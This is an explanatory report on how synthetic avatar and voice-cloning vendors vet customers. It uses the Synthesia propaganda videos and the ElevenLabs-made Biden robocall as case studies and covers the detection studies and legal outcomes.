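# Customer vetting duties for synthetic avatar and voice cloning vendors

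## What avatar and voice vendors sell, and what customer vetting means

Synthetic avatar and voice cloning services turn typed text into a video of a person speaking, or into speech in a chosen voice. Businesses use them for training films, advertisements and dubbing, and people who have lost the ability to speak use them to speak again. A vendor is a company that runs this software on its own servers and rents out access by the month, such as Synthesia and HeyGen for video or ElevenLabs for voices. Because every job passes through its servers, the vendor can see who is asking and for what. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account. Customer vetting is any check a vendor makes on who its customer is, whom the customer is copying, or what the customer wants to make. Propagandists and fraudsters have also rented these tools, and lawmakers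 have been debating whether vetting should stay voluntary.

### What the customer buys

A stock avatar is a ready-made digital presenter modelled on a paid actor. Any customer can pick one from a menu, type a script and get a video. A custom avatar is a digital presenter that the vendor makes from footage of a particular person at a customer's request, such as a chief executive who wants to make staff announcements without filming each one. Synthesia now also offers a type in between, where customers use an image model to design a presenter that isn't based on a real person.

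Vendors offer voices in the same varieties. Some are ready-made, some are generated from a description (young, female, Indian accent), and some are clones of a real person's voice. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* sets a minimum of ten seconds of audio and recommends a minute or two. Inworld's *Voice Cloning* advertises a copy from five seconds, and Mistral's *Text to Speech* from two or three, which is shorter than most people's voicemail greeting. A "professional" clone needs half an hour to three hours of recordings and several hours of processing.

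In late November 2026, HeyGen's *Flexible pricing plans for every creator and team*, Synthesia's *Pricing that scales with your needs* and ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* set out these monthly prices, leaving aside seasonal discounts:

| Product | Free plan | Cheapest paid plan that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock avatar, HeyGen | 500+ presenters, three watermarked one-minute videos, no credit card | $29, watermark removed |
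| Stock avatar, Synthesia | 9 presenters, ten minutes of video, watermarked | $19, 125+ presenters, logo removed |
| Custom avatar, HeyGen | One | $29 |
| Instant voice clone, ElevenLabs | None | $6 ($1 for the first month) |
| Professional voice clone, ElevenLabs | None | $22 ($11 for the first month) |

Most customers work through the vendor's website. Others use an API, which lets their own software send scripts and receive the finished audio or video. ElevenLabs does not let customers download a clone as a file, but a customer can give an API key to another service, which can then generate speech in the cloned voice. Inworld invites its business customers to let their own users clone voices when they sign up. The person who supplies the recording may then never deal with the vendor, so a vendor that vets only its direct customers will miss that person.

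### One video from sign-up to posting

When a customer signs up to make a one-minute news bulletin with a stock avatar as the presenter, the vendor gets an email address, an internet address and, on a paid plan, a payment card. The customer then picks a face and types the script. Because the vendor has the full script before any video exists, it can screen the request before producing anything, which is called pre-generation moderation. According to Synthesia's *Content Moderation*, the company can flag problems in a draft script before the customer generates the video, and it also has a manual review process and a route for appeals.

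Generation takes place on the vendor's machines, so the vendor can keep a record of it. ElevenLabs says it can trace all audio from its models back to the user who made it. Once the customer downloads an ordinary video file, the vendor can no longer see how it is used, unless the customer leaves the video on a page the vendor hosts.

A distribution platform, such as a social network or video site, sees the account that uploads the file, how widely the video spreads and what viewers report. It has no access to the vendor's customer records and may not know that a vendor was involved. Provenance marking is meant to close this gap with a label, watermark or signed metadata showing that content is synthetic and where it came from. According to ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company uses C2PA, an open standard for such metadata, and offers a public classifier that anyone can use to check whether a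 clip came from its tools. The platform still has to check for the metadata or run the classifier. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) also points out that compression and re-encoding during distribution transform the signals that detection software relies on.

The viewer sees a face, a caption and an account name, plus a logo if the customer stayed on the free plan. A person who gets a phone call hears only the voice.

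### What listeners can tell by ear

Customer vetting would matter less if people could tell cloned voices from real ones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether they can. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant tool, which anyone can buy, and played the clones to 604 people in two experiments.

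In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some clips were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not just agreeing to everything. In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips and labeled each one real or AI-generated. They correctly labeled 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would score 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

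The test conditions differ from those of a scam call in ways that could make fakes either harder or easier to detect. The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better on longer ones. The speakers were strangers, whereas a fraudster usually copies someone the victim knows. But listeners in the labelling experiment knew to expect fakes, unlike a parent answering the phone.

Listeners mostly do worse in later studies. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 British listeners sorted real voices from ElevenLabs clones. They called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another group of 50 heard invented voices, which copy nobody, and called them human only 41% of the time, against 81% for real voices. So the voices that can impersonate someone were also much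 harder to detect. Lavan and colleagues cleaned up the recordings and regenerated flawed clips, steps that only a careful fraudster would take.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reused those voice clips with 172 people aged 18 to 30, who got 54% right. The same people scored 65% on still photographs of faces. Their confidence in their answers about voices did not predict whether they were correct. Because it reused the clips, the study adds evidence about listeners but not about voice clones in general. Training may not help listeners. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without improving their answers.

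*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found voice clones slightly less convincing. It collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures, cloned with a tool from the vendor Cartesia. Listeners heard a clone and its source as the same person only 59% of the time, well below the figure in Barrington and colleagues. But they recognised two real recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time, probably because those came from different interviews with different microphones, so the clones fell ten points short of genuine recordings.

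The evidence is more mixed for video with sound. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which viewers barely beat chance and another in which they caught fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. For voices, though, relying on listeners to notice a fake is a weak safeguard, which is a reason to focus on the vendor.

### Know your customer, as banks practise it

The usual model for vendor checks is know-your-customer, or KYC, the routine banks must follow so that criminals cannot use accounts anonymously. It has four parts. First, the bank identifies the customer, which for a personal account in America means collecting a name, date of birth, address and identification number. Second, it verifies those details against a document such as a driving licence, or against outside databases. Third, it works out what the account is for, so that it can recognise normal activity. Fourth,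 it monitors the account. If a small bakery's account starts receiving large transfers from abroad and emptying within the hour, the bank has to ask why, and report the activity to the authorities if the explanation is unsatisfactory.

Software companies that talk about KYC often mean only the first half, which is checking identity. When the AI company Anthropic verifies a user of its chatbot Claude, it asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and says that this typically takes under five minutes. This establishes the user's name but not what they intend to do. A bank would have to ask about that and then compare the answer with the customer's activity. A payment card establishes even less than an ID check, since cards can be stolen.

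### Four checks that are easy to confuse

Verifying a customer's identity does not rule out misuse. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) mentions a high school athletic director who cloned his principal's voice to fabricate racist statements. A vendor that checked the director's ID would have found nothing wrong with it, so the vendor needed to ask whether the principal had agreed to the cloning.

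Consent verification is a technical check that the copied person agreed to be copied. Synthesia's *Photo Avatars Content Moderation* requires the person in a customer's uploaded photo to record a live video, giving consent aloud and reading out a passcode. Synthesia rejects the request if the faces differ or the video looks like a replay. For professional clones, ElevenLabs compares fresh recordings with the uploaded samples. For instant clones, it only asks customers to confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice. This is self-attestation, a statement by the customer that the vendor doesn't check. Speechify asks for the speaker's full name and email address, which a dishonest customer can enter as easily as tick a box.

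A consent check confirms that the person being cloned has agreed, so even a perfect one lets through a fraudster who clones himself to sell shares in a company that doesn't exist. Stock avatars raise the same problem, because the actor gave consent by contract before the customer signed up. That is how Synthesia's presenters could end up reading pro-China propaganda in the Wolf News videos.

**What is the purpose?** Vendors can ask customers how they plan to use the product, or they can restrict whole categories of use. Synthesia's *Disagreeable Content* allows only customers on the top-priced Enterprise plan to make videos about current events or politics, and requires them to use a custom avatar. Synthesia also bars stock avatars from paid social media advertising. A customer with an acceptable purpose can still submit a script that breaks the rules. For example, a licensed clinic has an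 acceptable reason to make a patient information video, but Synthesia forbids a script that promises a miraculous cure.

Screening the script is the easiest check to automate, and it suits lies that are evident from the text. It works badly when the harm depends on who appears to be speaking. "It's me, I've lost my phone, can you ring me on this number?" breaks no acceptable-use policy (the vendor's rules on what customers may make), but spoken by a clone of somebody's daughter it is the opening of a fraud, which the vendor could catch only by checking consent. Screening can also block legitimate scripts, since a bank's fraud-awareness course contains many sentences that fraudsters use. Synthesia handles this by allowing guides to banking scams with custom avatars but not with stock ones.

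### Three kinds of legal duty

A law can require vendors to identify their customers, as banking law requires of banks. A vendor then breaks the law by opening an account without the check, even if the customer never misuses the service. China imposes a real-name requirement like this on generation services. Such a rule is easy to audit, but it applies to every customer, honest or not, and covers only identity unless the law requires more.

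Under liability for careless supply, vendors choose their own checks and may have to pay afterwards if a customer causes harm. If a customer uses a cloned voice to steal someone's savings, the victim or a regulator can argue that the vendor should have foreseen the fraud and did too little to prevent it. The American doctrine of means and instrumentalities similarly holds a firm liable for supplying others with the tools of deception. With this approach, a consent check or a script filter may count for more than a copy of a passport. The weakness is that vendors don't know in advance how much checking is enough, and a court can usually tell them only after someone has lost money.

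A duty to mark output requires the vendor to make sure that synthetic content carries a label or machine-readable mark, but not to check the customer. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act impose this duty. Gazis and colleagues discuss them alongside the EU's Digital Services Act, which places separate duties on platforms. In the savings case, a vendor that properly marked the audio would have fully met its marking duty, even though the victim, listening on the phone, could not have seen the mark.

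American proposals have leaned towards disclosure. Sharma and colleagues compared US bills, laws and policy documents that bear on synthetic voices, and found that every proposed bill required some disclosure of AI practices, though the bills differed on what must be disclosed and to whom. The measures they list range from labels on political advertisements to a ban on unauthorised digital replicas. None is meant to make vendors identify their customers.

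## Synthesia: stock avatars in state propaganda

No law obliged Synthesia to vet its customers in 2022, so the company wrote its own rules. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, an investigation from early 2023, reports that Synthesia's website then promised not to offer the software for public use, to screen all content before releasing it to "trusted clients", and not to tolerate political material. By the time the investigation came out, customers had used its stock avatars in videos promoting the interests of the Chinese Communist Party and praising Burkina Faso's military junta. Videos defending Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela appeared at about the same time.

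### Wolf News

Graphika, a company that studies how political campaigns spread online, has tracked Spamouflage since 2019. This pro-Chinese network uses fake accounts to push large amounts of crude political content. In late 2022 Graphika's analysts saw it promoting two videos on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube under the brand of Wolf News, an outlet that probably does not exist. One accused the US government of meeting gun violence with "empty rhetoric". The other stressed the importance of cooperation between China and the United States to the world's economic recovery.

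Graphika's analysts first thought the male and female anchors were hired actors, because an unrelated campaign in Pakistan had paid commercial script readers to present fake news reports in 2021. They then ran reverse image searches and found the same two people promoting unrelated businesses in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the man said, "Hello, my name is Mr. Cruise. And I'm an avatar." Both faces were in Synthesia's online catalogue, under the names Jason and Anna. Graphika called the match "almost certain" because it was based on faces, not account records.

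A Synthesia subscription started at $30 a month, and the software could make a video in minutes. None of the videos Graphika found had more than 300 views, and their English scripts were full of grammatical errors. Graphika thought the avatars had made the network's videos faster and cheaper to produce, but no more persuasive.

According to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*, Synthesia had four people watching for violations. It banned the subscribers behind Wolf News, and its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, took full responsibility for the lapse. But Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reports that when he saw one of the videos, he said, "It's very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation." It adds that he expected the task to become harder and wanted policymakers to set rules.

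Riparbelli was right that a moderator could not have shown either script to be false, since both expressed opinions that an American newspaper might have printed. But Synthesia's rule covered political content whether or not it was true, and a reviewer could see that a script about Washington's failures on gun violence was political without checking any facts. The invented news outlet and the network of fake accounts behind it made the videos deceptive, and a moderator reading only the script might have seen neither.

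### The Burkina Faso videos

Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022. In late January 2023, a video began to circulate in which an avatar with an American accent introduced herself as Alisha, a pan-Africanist, and urged the Burkinabe people to support "the authorities of the transition". She ended with "Homeland or death. We shall overcome." In a similar clip, several other avatars read the same script.

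VICE's *Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup* (2023) confirmed that both videos came from Synthesia. A pro-junta commentator who had posted the second clip on Facebook told VICE that he found it on WhatsApp and hadn't known it was made with AI. An Africa specialist at the US Congressional Research Service shared the other on Twitter, where it spread widely. Nobody has a reliable count of viewers because much of the sharing took place in private WhatsApp chats. Tracy Harwood, a professor of digital culture, told VICE she would be surprised if anyone had fallen for the videos.

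Synthesia, the only organisation known to hold the customer's account details, banned the customer but declined to name them. Some Twitter users blamed the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company, without evidence. The ban stopped one account, but the public still did not know who was campaigning for the junta.

Riparbelli's explanation was that the scripts used no explicit language and required "deep contextual understanding". This is harder to accept than his remark about Wolf News, because a script calling for a country's people to rally behind its military rulers is clearly political. VICE also found a promotional video on Synthesia's YouTube account in which one of the same avatars said that the company's moderators made it "impossible to spread misinformation, disinformation or obscenity" with its software.

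### House of News

In February 2023, five videos with English-speaking presenters and Spanish subtitles appeared on a YouTube channel called House of News Español. A blond avatar named Noah presented a report on whether Venezuela was "really as destroyed as the media has claimed", describing full hotels and crowded beaches at carnival. Another, Daren, reported spending of $10 million on tickets and $7 million on food at a baseball tournament in Caracas. A third, Emma, presented allegations that the opposition had mismanaged about $150 million.

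By VICE's figure, the software cost $30 a month, but this campaign also had money for distribution. El País' *They're not TV anchors, they're avatars* (2023) reported that the videos ran as paid advertising on TikTok and that the state broadcaster, Venezolana de Televisión, aired them. Noah's video alone had 270,000 views on YouTube, and Misbar's *The Dark Side of AI Propaganda in Venezuela* (2023) put the total at nearly 716,000. The scripts were no better than those of Wolf News, but the audience was more than a thousand times larger because of the advertising and the national broadcasts.

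Adrián González, who runs the Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News, told VICE that minor pro-government personalities shared the clips as favourable coverage from abroad. Television hosts then played them straight from Twitter, he said, so that they could disclaim responsibility for the content. He thought the makers were addressing Venezuelans, most of whom would not notice the broken English that foreigners laughed at.

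González's group analyzed the videos and warned about them, and Noah and Daren were easy to find in Synthesia's catalogue of more than a hundred faces. When VICE asked whether the videos broke its rules, Synthesia did not say. Soon after the article came out, it announced that it had banned the user and begun an urgent review of its moderation. A few weeks later, The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) reported a more flattering account from the company, which said it had banned the client as soon as an employee spotted the video on Twitter. The two accounts may be compatible. Either way, Synthesia learned what its customer was doing from social media, after its screening had let the scripts through. YouTube suspended House of News and four other accounts in March.

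The Venezuelan government denied any relationship with the channel. *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023), a report by the private intelligence firm Nisos, identified a likely operator, a marketing specialist living in Venezuela. Days before House of News published its baseball story, he had posted a video with the same wording and sales figures. His employer had held at least three contracts with a state-linked mining company, but Nisos found no direct link between the channel and the government. Nisos presents its findings as probabilities. The matching script is strong evidence, but Nisos also lists similarities between two logos, which are not strong evidence.

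### The actors behind the avatars

The presenters' faces belonged to real people. Dan Dewhirst, a British actor, sold Synthesia the use of his likeness during the pandemic, when he had little other work. According to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?*, he worried about how much the contract allowed and consulted his agent, his union and lawyers. Synthesia assured him that nobody would use his avatar for illegal or unsavoury purposes. About two years later, someone sent him a clip of it reading the Venezuelan propaganda.

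In October 2024 the Guardian published an investigation into several actors and models who had found their avatars speaking for authoritarian governments. Futurism highlighted two of its interviews, in which Mark Torres feared people would think he was "involved in the coup" in Burkina Faso and Dewhirst said he might have lost clients. Both had agreed to the avatar for money but had no say over the scripts, a difficulty that victims of ordinary deepfakes do not face.

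Futurism reported that Synthesia paid thousands of dollars for a single day's filming. FirstMark's *Synthesia launches talent experience program* describes the usual terms as a flat fee for a three-year licence. Neither Far Out nor International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* mentions any compensation for the misuse. Synthesia has created a $1 million pool of company shares for actors whose avatars have been popular with customers or featured in marketing, so an actor whose avatar was popular only with a propagandist would receive nothing from it.

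In a statement released by Equity, the British performers' union, Dewhirst called for "cast iron safeguards". Equity's film and television members have since voted by 99.6% to refuse digital scanning on set, IBC reported. The ballot was indicative, so it gives them no legal right to take industrial action. It also concerns film sets, whereas Dewhirst sold his likeness directly to a software company. According to Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026), the UK has no specific right that protects a person's digital likeness, and in March 2026 a House of Lords committee recommended new protections against unauthorised replicas. Because Dewhirst had authorised his replica, a new right would help someone in his position only if it covered uses beyond those the person agreed to.

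People who appear in videos made by Synthesia's customers can complain to the company. Under its *Content Integrity Policy*, staff check whether the video is still available from Synthesia's own services, notify the customer and ask for a response, and may then remove it. Synthesia does not promise to get copies removed from other sites, and in these three episodes the copies that mattered were on YouTube, WhatsApp and Venezuelan television.

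### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

Synthesia already had most of the relevant rules when the propaganda appeared. In evidence to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, it cited its July 2022 terms as the latest version and said that software and human moderators screened all content before customers received it. Nobody could make an avatar of a real person without that person's explicit recorded consent. Customers could not use stock avatars for content about religion, race, politics, gender or sexuality, or to share first-person experiences, because the actors might not want the association. Synthesia did not yet have know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks at sign-up but intended to add them "as we continue to scale".

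After House of News, the company banned all content in the style of a news report, added a digital watermark and promised to review each video more strictly. It also let moderators see whether a user's earlier requests had been rejected, which they could not do until 2023. This would help them spot someone trying variations on a forbidden script.

Synthesia's complete ban on news did not last. On 10 October 2024, International Business Times reported, the company announced that only customers with an enterprise account and a custom avatar could create and distribute political content. Its published rules now apply the same two conditions to videos about current events. Neither condition is an identity check. There may also be an exception for stock avatars. *Synthesia Acceptable Use Policy*, a third-party summary by ConductAtlas, describes news broadcasts and political campaigns as uses of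 stock avatars that need written consent.

Synthesia's help pages now set more specific limits on other uses of stock avatars, forbidding customers to make them express an opinion or personal preference as their own, or to present them as employees or real people without disclosure. The line "My name is Alisha and I'm a Pan-Africanist" would plainly break the first rule. Customers may not use any type of avatar to impersonate a private or public individual, although they may use custom avatars for respectful satire.

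Riparbelli defended this approach in November 2024, in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published as *Scaling up* (2024). He said strict moderation might have deprived Synthesia of viral clips that would have brought it attention, but large companies preferred to buy from a firm they considered ethical. He also said his customers were mainly Fortune 500 companies. A vendor with such customers loses almost no revenue by refusing a propagandist who pays $30, and it protects much larger contracts. A vendor that relies on small subscriptions would lose more by refusing.

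Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs and policy, announced a yearly transparency report in May 2025 in *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025). The figures in it are therefore the company's own.

In April 2026 Synthesia relaxed its enforcement in two ways. It tried to reduce the number of legitimate videos blocked by its filters, which it had deliberately made strict at first. It also began letting customers edit and resubmit videos that fail moderation, when previously they could lose the whole project. Most people who trip a filter in a training video will welcome both changes. But a propagandist can also use resubmission, together with the warnings that now appear as a customer types, to learn which words to remove. Catching the propagandist then depends on whether moderators notice a series of near-identical attempts.

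The same update extended the custom category to presenters that a customer designs with an image model. These fall under the looser rules for custom avatars because no actor needs protecting, but it makes no difference to someone watching a fake newscast whether the anchor's face belongs to a real actor. Synthesia relies on its own controls and on the outside companies that supply the image models to block attempts to copy a real person's face without consent. Customers still may not create avatars of celebrities, public figures or the dead.

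In June 2026 Synthesia brought in Cinder, a company that makes moderation software. Voica (2026) explains in *Why we're partnering with Cinder* that Cinder's classifiers assess every script before the system generates any video. An AI agent then reviews each decision, gathers context and sends a human only the cases that need judgement. The reviewers' decisions help retrain the classifiers.

Voica also gives figures for the moderation system that Cinder is extending:

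| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed automatically | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Items removed automatically | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Items sent to human review | 792,586 | 441,086 |
| Items removed by human reviewers | 138,692 | 70,272 |

Automated removals rose from about 5% of reviewed items to about 7%. Customers appealed 12,450 decisions in 2025 and won about 31% of the appeals, so the filters block some legitimate work. The company closed 787 accounts for repeated violations, roughly one for every 1,160 items removed, which suggests that it treats most violations as mistakes. These figures don't show how many propaganda scripts passed, because moderators can count only what they catch. The fall in human review also conflicts with Riparbelli's 2023 statement that recognising scripts like Alisha's takes contextual understanding, unless the new agent is good at understanding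 context.

Neither of the 2026 announcements includes the plan to add KYC checks. The company's website offers visitors one free avatar video without sign-up or a credit card. Synthesia has no customer identity to check for these visitors, so the only safeguards on their videos are the script filter and the watermark.

### Which checks would have stopped the videos

Against the four kinds of check that a vendor can make, the three episodes come out as follows:

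| Check | Wolf News | Burkina Faso | House of News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Unclear, customer not named | Unclear, customer not named | Probably not |
| Did the copied person agree? | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| What is the purpose? | Yes, if political use needs a vetted account | Yes, on the same condition | Partly |
| What does the script say? | Yes, by topic | Yes, easily | Some videos |

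Consent verification was irrelevant in all of these cases because the actors had signed contracts. If Nisos is right about House of News, the customer was a working marketing professional with a real name and employer, and he would have passed an identity check. The check would still have given Synthesia a verified name, and a propagandist who knew that might have hesitated. A network such as Spamouflage, which uses fake personas, might have struggled with a document check or paid someone to take it.

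Screening by topic is the most suitable check, and Synthesia had the rule it needed in 2022. The gun violence script, the appeal for Traoré and the attack on the Venezuelan opposition were all recognisably political. Noah's script about beaches and Daren's about baseball revenue are much harder to identify as political. A tourism board could commission nearly the same words, and a marketing specialist could truthfully describe the job as marketing. Nearly half of the Noah video was phone footage about holiday packages, and an editor can add such footage and a news logo after downloading the avatar's part. A moderator who sees only the script may therefore have no sign that the finished video will be made to look like a newscast.

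For the same reason, the 2024 enterprise rule is weaker than it looks. It would have stopped all three customers from making political videos with a stock avatar on a cheap plan only if the screening had recognised their scripts as political. A company with an enterprise account would face fewer obstacles, and governments and their contractors can afford one.

Outsiders have tested the system at least twice. According to International Business Times, a Guardian investigation in October 2024 concluded that misuse of the platform was still alarmingly easy. The International Business Times summary gives no example of a script that got through, so it is unclear whether the Guardian found a gap in the topic rules or used a script that looked as innocuous as the baseball story. In spring 2026 the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF tried several AI video tools for a programme about scams. By Voica's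 account, Synthesia blocked non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and cryptocurrency scams, while several competitors produced all of them. This favourable result comes from a company announcement, and journalists tend to test with blatant requests, which script filters handle best.

### Propaganda after the bans

Propaganda for the same governments has continued in other forms. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Burkina Faso, the World's Disinformation Lab, Is an International Security Disaster* (2025) describes deepfakes, seen by millions, that show stars such as Justin Bieber and Beyoncé adoring Traoré. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power* reports hundreds of fake clips in his favour. Neither links the clips to Synthesia, whose ban on celebrity avatars would exclude the Bieber and Beyoncé videos.

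In Venezuela, propagandists returned to human presenters. LatAm Journalism Review's *Coordinated YouTube campaign aims to legitimize image of Venezuela's Delcy Rodríguez* reports on more than 50 fake newscasts promoting the interim president. The presenters were actors and models based in Argentina, some with dubbing experience that helped them imitate the accent of each newscast's supposed country of origin. The campaign's 14 channels drew 32 million views, over forty times the total for House of News. Caracas Chronicles' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* (2026) later put the figure at more than 47 million and traced the operation to an Argentine firm. A campaign with that much money can hire actors instead of using avatars, so vetting by vendors mainly hinders people with smaller budgets, who are attracted by a price of $30 a month.

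It is harder to say whether propagandists have kept using Synthesia. The three episodes that investigators tied to it in detail date from 2022 and early 2023, and pro-Russian campaigns have since turned to synthetic media too. But Graphika could identify the vendor because the avatars Jason and Anna were also in Synthesia's catalogue and in other companies' marketing videos. A presenter that a customer designs from scratch appears in neither, so the same search would find nothing. Watermarks are not a dependable substitute, as DW notes that the labels Synthesia and other vendors add are sometimes faint, and that people crop them out or ignore them. A lack of new cases could mean that moderation has improved or that outsiders can no longer recognise the product.

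Strict rules on news also shut out people with good reasons to use an avatar. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the authorities detained nine journalists and charged four with terrorism. Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024) describes how independent outlets responded with Operación Retuit, in which two avatars presented verified reporting so that no journalist had to show their face. In the first video, the avatars said that they were AI-generated and that journalists had written the content. Synthesia's 2023 ban on news-style content would have blocked this project as well as House of News. Under the current rules, a small newsroom would need the most expensive plan and a custom avatar. Basing that avatar on one of its own reporters would expose the reporter's face, so the newsroom would have to invent a presenter,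 which a propagandist could also do.

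## ElevenLabs: the cloned Biden robocall

Synthesia never named the customers behind the propaganda videos made with its software, so outsiders can only guess what an identity check would have shown. For the January 2024 robocall that imitated President Joe Biden, investigators and reporters established who ordered the recording, who made it with ElevenLabs' software and who transmitted it to voters. The maker had an account under his main email address, so the case is a fair test of what vetting him would have achieved.

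### From a script to 9,581 calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had spent two decades on mostly Democratic campaigns. That winter the presidential campaign of Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the nomination, paid him almost $260,000, mainly for help getting on state ballots. The campaign denied knowing about the robocall, and Kramer said he had acted for nobody else. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) found no evidence that the campaign had ordered it.

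The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, fined Kramer in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which reconstructs the weekend from emails and texts. On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that phones lists of people and plays them a recording, to make perhaps 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who experimented with AI. It told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. Carpenter generated the speech with ElevenLabs and emailed back two versions at 10:13.

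Carpenter told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1, the same introductory price as today. *How a magician who has never voted found himself at the center* (Tolan, de Puy Kamp and Lah) quotes him as saying "five minutes, ten tops". Kramer's father paid him $150 through Venmo. Carpenter had already imitated Senator Lindsey Graham for Kramer, who first approached him about a voice project in September 2023. Carpenter said he believed the campaigns had authorised the recordings and that Kramer was working for Biden.

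Kramer also needed a phone number to display on caller ID. Biden was not on the ballot because New Hampshire's primary defied the party's calendar, so his supporters were running a write-in campaign. Kramer looked up that campaign's filings and chose the number of its treasurer, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, because people are more likely to answer a local call. Displaying a false number is called spoofing. Voice Broadcasting added a closing line, in a different voice, telling listeners to call the same number to stop getting calls.

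The last of 9,581 calls went out on Sunday evening, 34 hours after Kramer emailed the script. The former chair was at dinner when strangers began ringing back, and reported the calls to the state attorney general the next morning. Early news reports put the number of recipients as high as 25,000, the number Kramer had first enquired about. Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call. The three voters who later sued over it had all recognised it as a fake and voted.

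### Two traces that led to different people

Pindrop, which sells software for detecting voice fraud, tried to identify the tool. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, describe how its researchers removed noise and silence from a recording of the call, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. According to NBC New York, Pindrop estimated a 99% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs or from a system with similar components. That estimate did not rule out another product, and Pindrop had a commercial interest in the result. Carpenter's later demonstration to NBC News removed the doubt.

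ElevenLabs' own public classifier did much worse at first. It returned a 2% likelihood that the recording released by the attorney general's office was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs, and 84% for Pindrop's cleaned version. A moderator on the company's support channel said that the classifier needed the raw file, which people who receive a phone call don't have.

After hearing of Pindrop's findings, ElevenLabs traced the audio to an account and suspended it, by 26 January according to press reports. Carpenter showed NBC News the suspension notice, which gave the reason as "unusual activity". ElevenLabs was able to trace the audio as it had promised, but the primary had already taken place on 23 January.

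Meanwhile, the phone industry's traceback group followed the calls back from Lingo Telecom, the Texas company that had put many of them onto the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a sister company whose client was Kramer. Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Spoofing changes the number the recipient sees, but each company still has records of its own customer. Life's 7 February answer to the subpoena already identified Kramer as the client.

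ElevenLabs' records could lead only to Carpenter, and the phone records only to Kramer. The link between the two men became public on 23 February, when Carpenter told reporters his story and shared text messages in which Kramer had sent him news of the investigation and the word "Shhhhhhh". Four weeks after ElevenLabs closed his account, Carpenter told Tolan and colleagues that no authority had contacted him about the robocall, so either the company had not passed on his name or investigators had not acted on it. Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether the company had shared his payment details.

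### Fines, a trial and a lawsuit

By late 2026 the consequences stood as follows:

| Who | Part in the call | Known legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Ordered and directed it | $6 million FCC fine, unpaid; acquitted on 22 criminal counts; $22,500 civil judgment, which he refused to pay |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Sent the calls | Consent judgment in the civil suit |
| Lingo Telecom | Put 3,978 of the calls on the network | $1 million penalty with know-your-customer terms; settled the civil suit |
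| Paul Carpenter | Made the audio | None |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the software | None |

The FCC fined Kramer for displaying a false caller ID number, not for using a cloned voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids transmitting misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of the call's content. Staff verified 3,000 of the calls, and the commission set a penalty of $1,000 for each, then doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was so serious. In a separate ruling on 8 February 2024, the commission decided that AI-generated speech counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts robocalls made without the recipient's consent.

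Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay, and he may never have to. In June, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) that an FCC order of this type creates no duty to pay. Ignoring one brings no interest or penalty. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove its case from the beginning, before a jury if the defendant wants one. The deadline in Kramer's case is September 2029, and the department does not appear to have sued.

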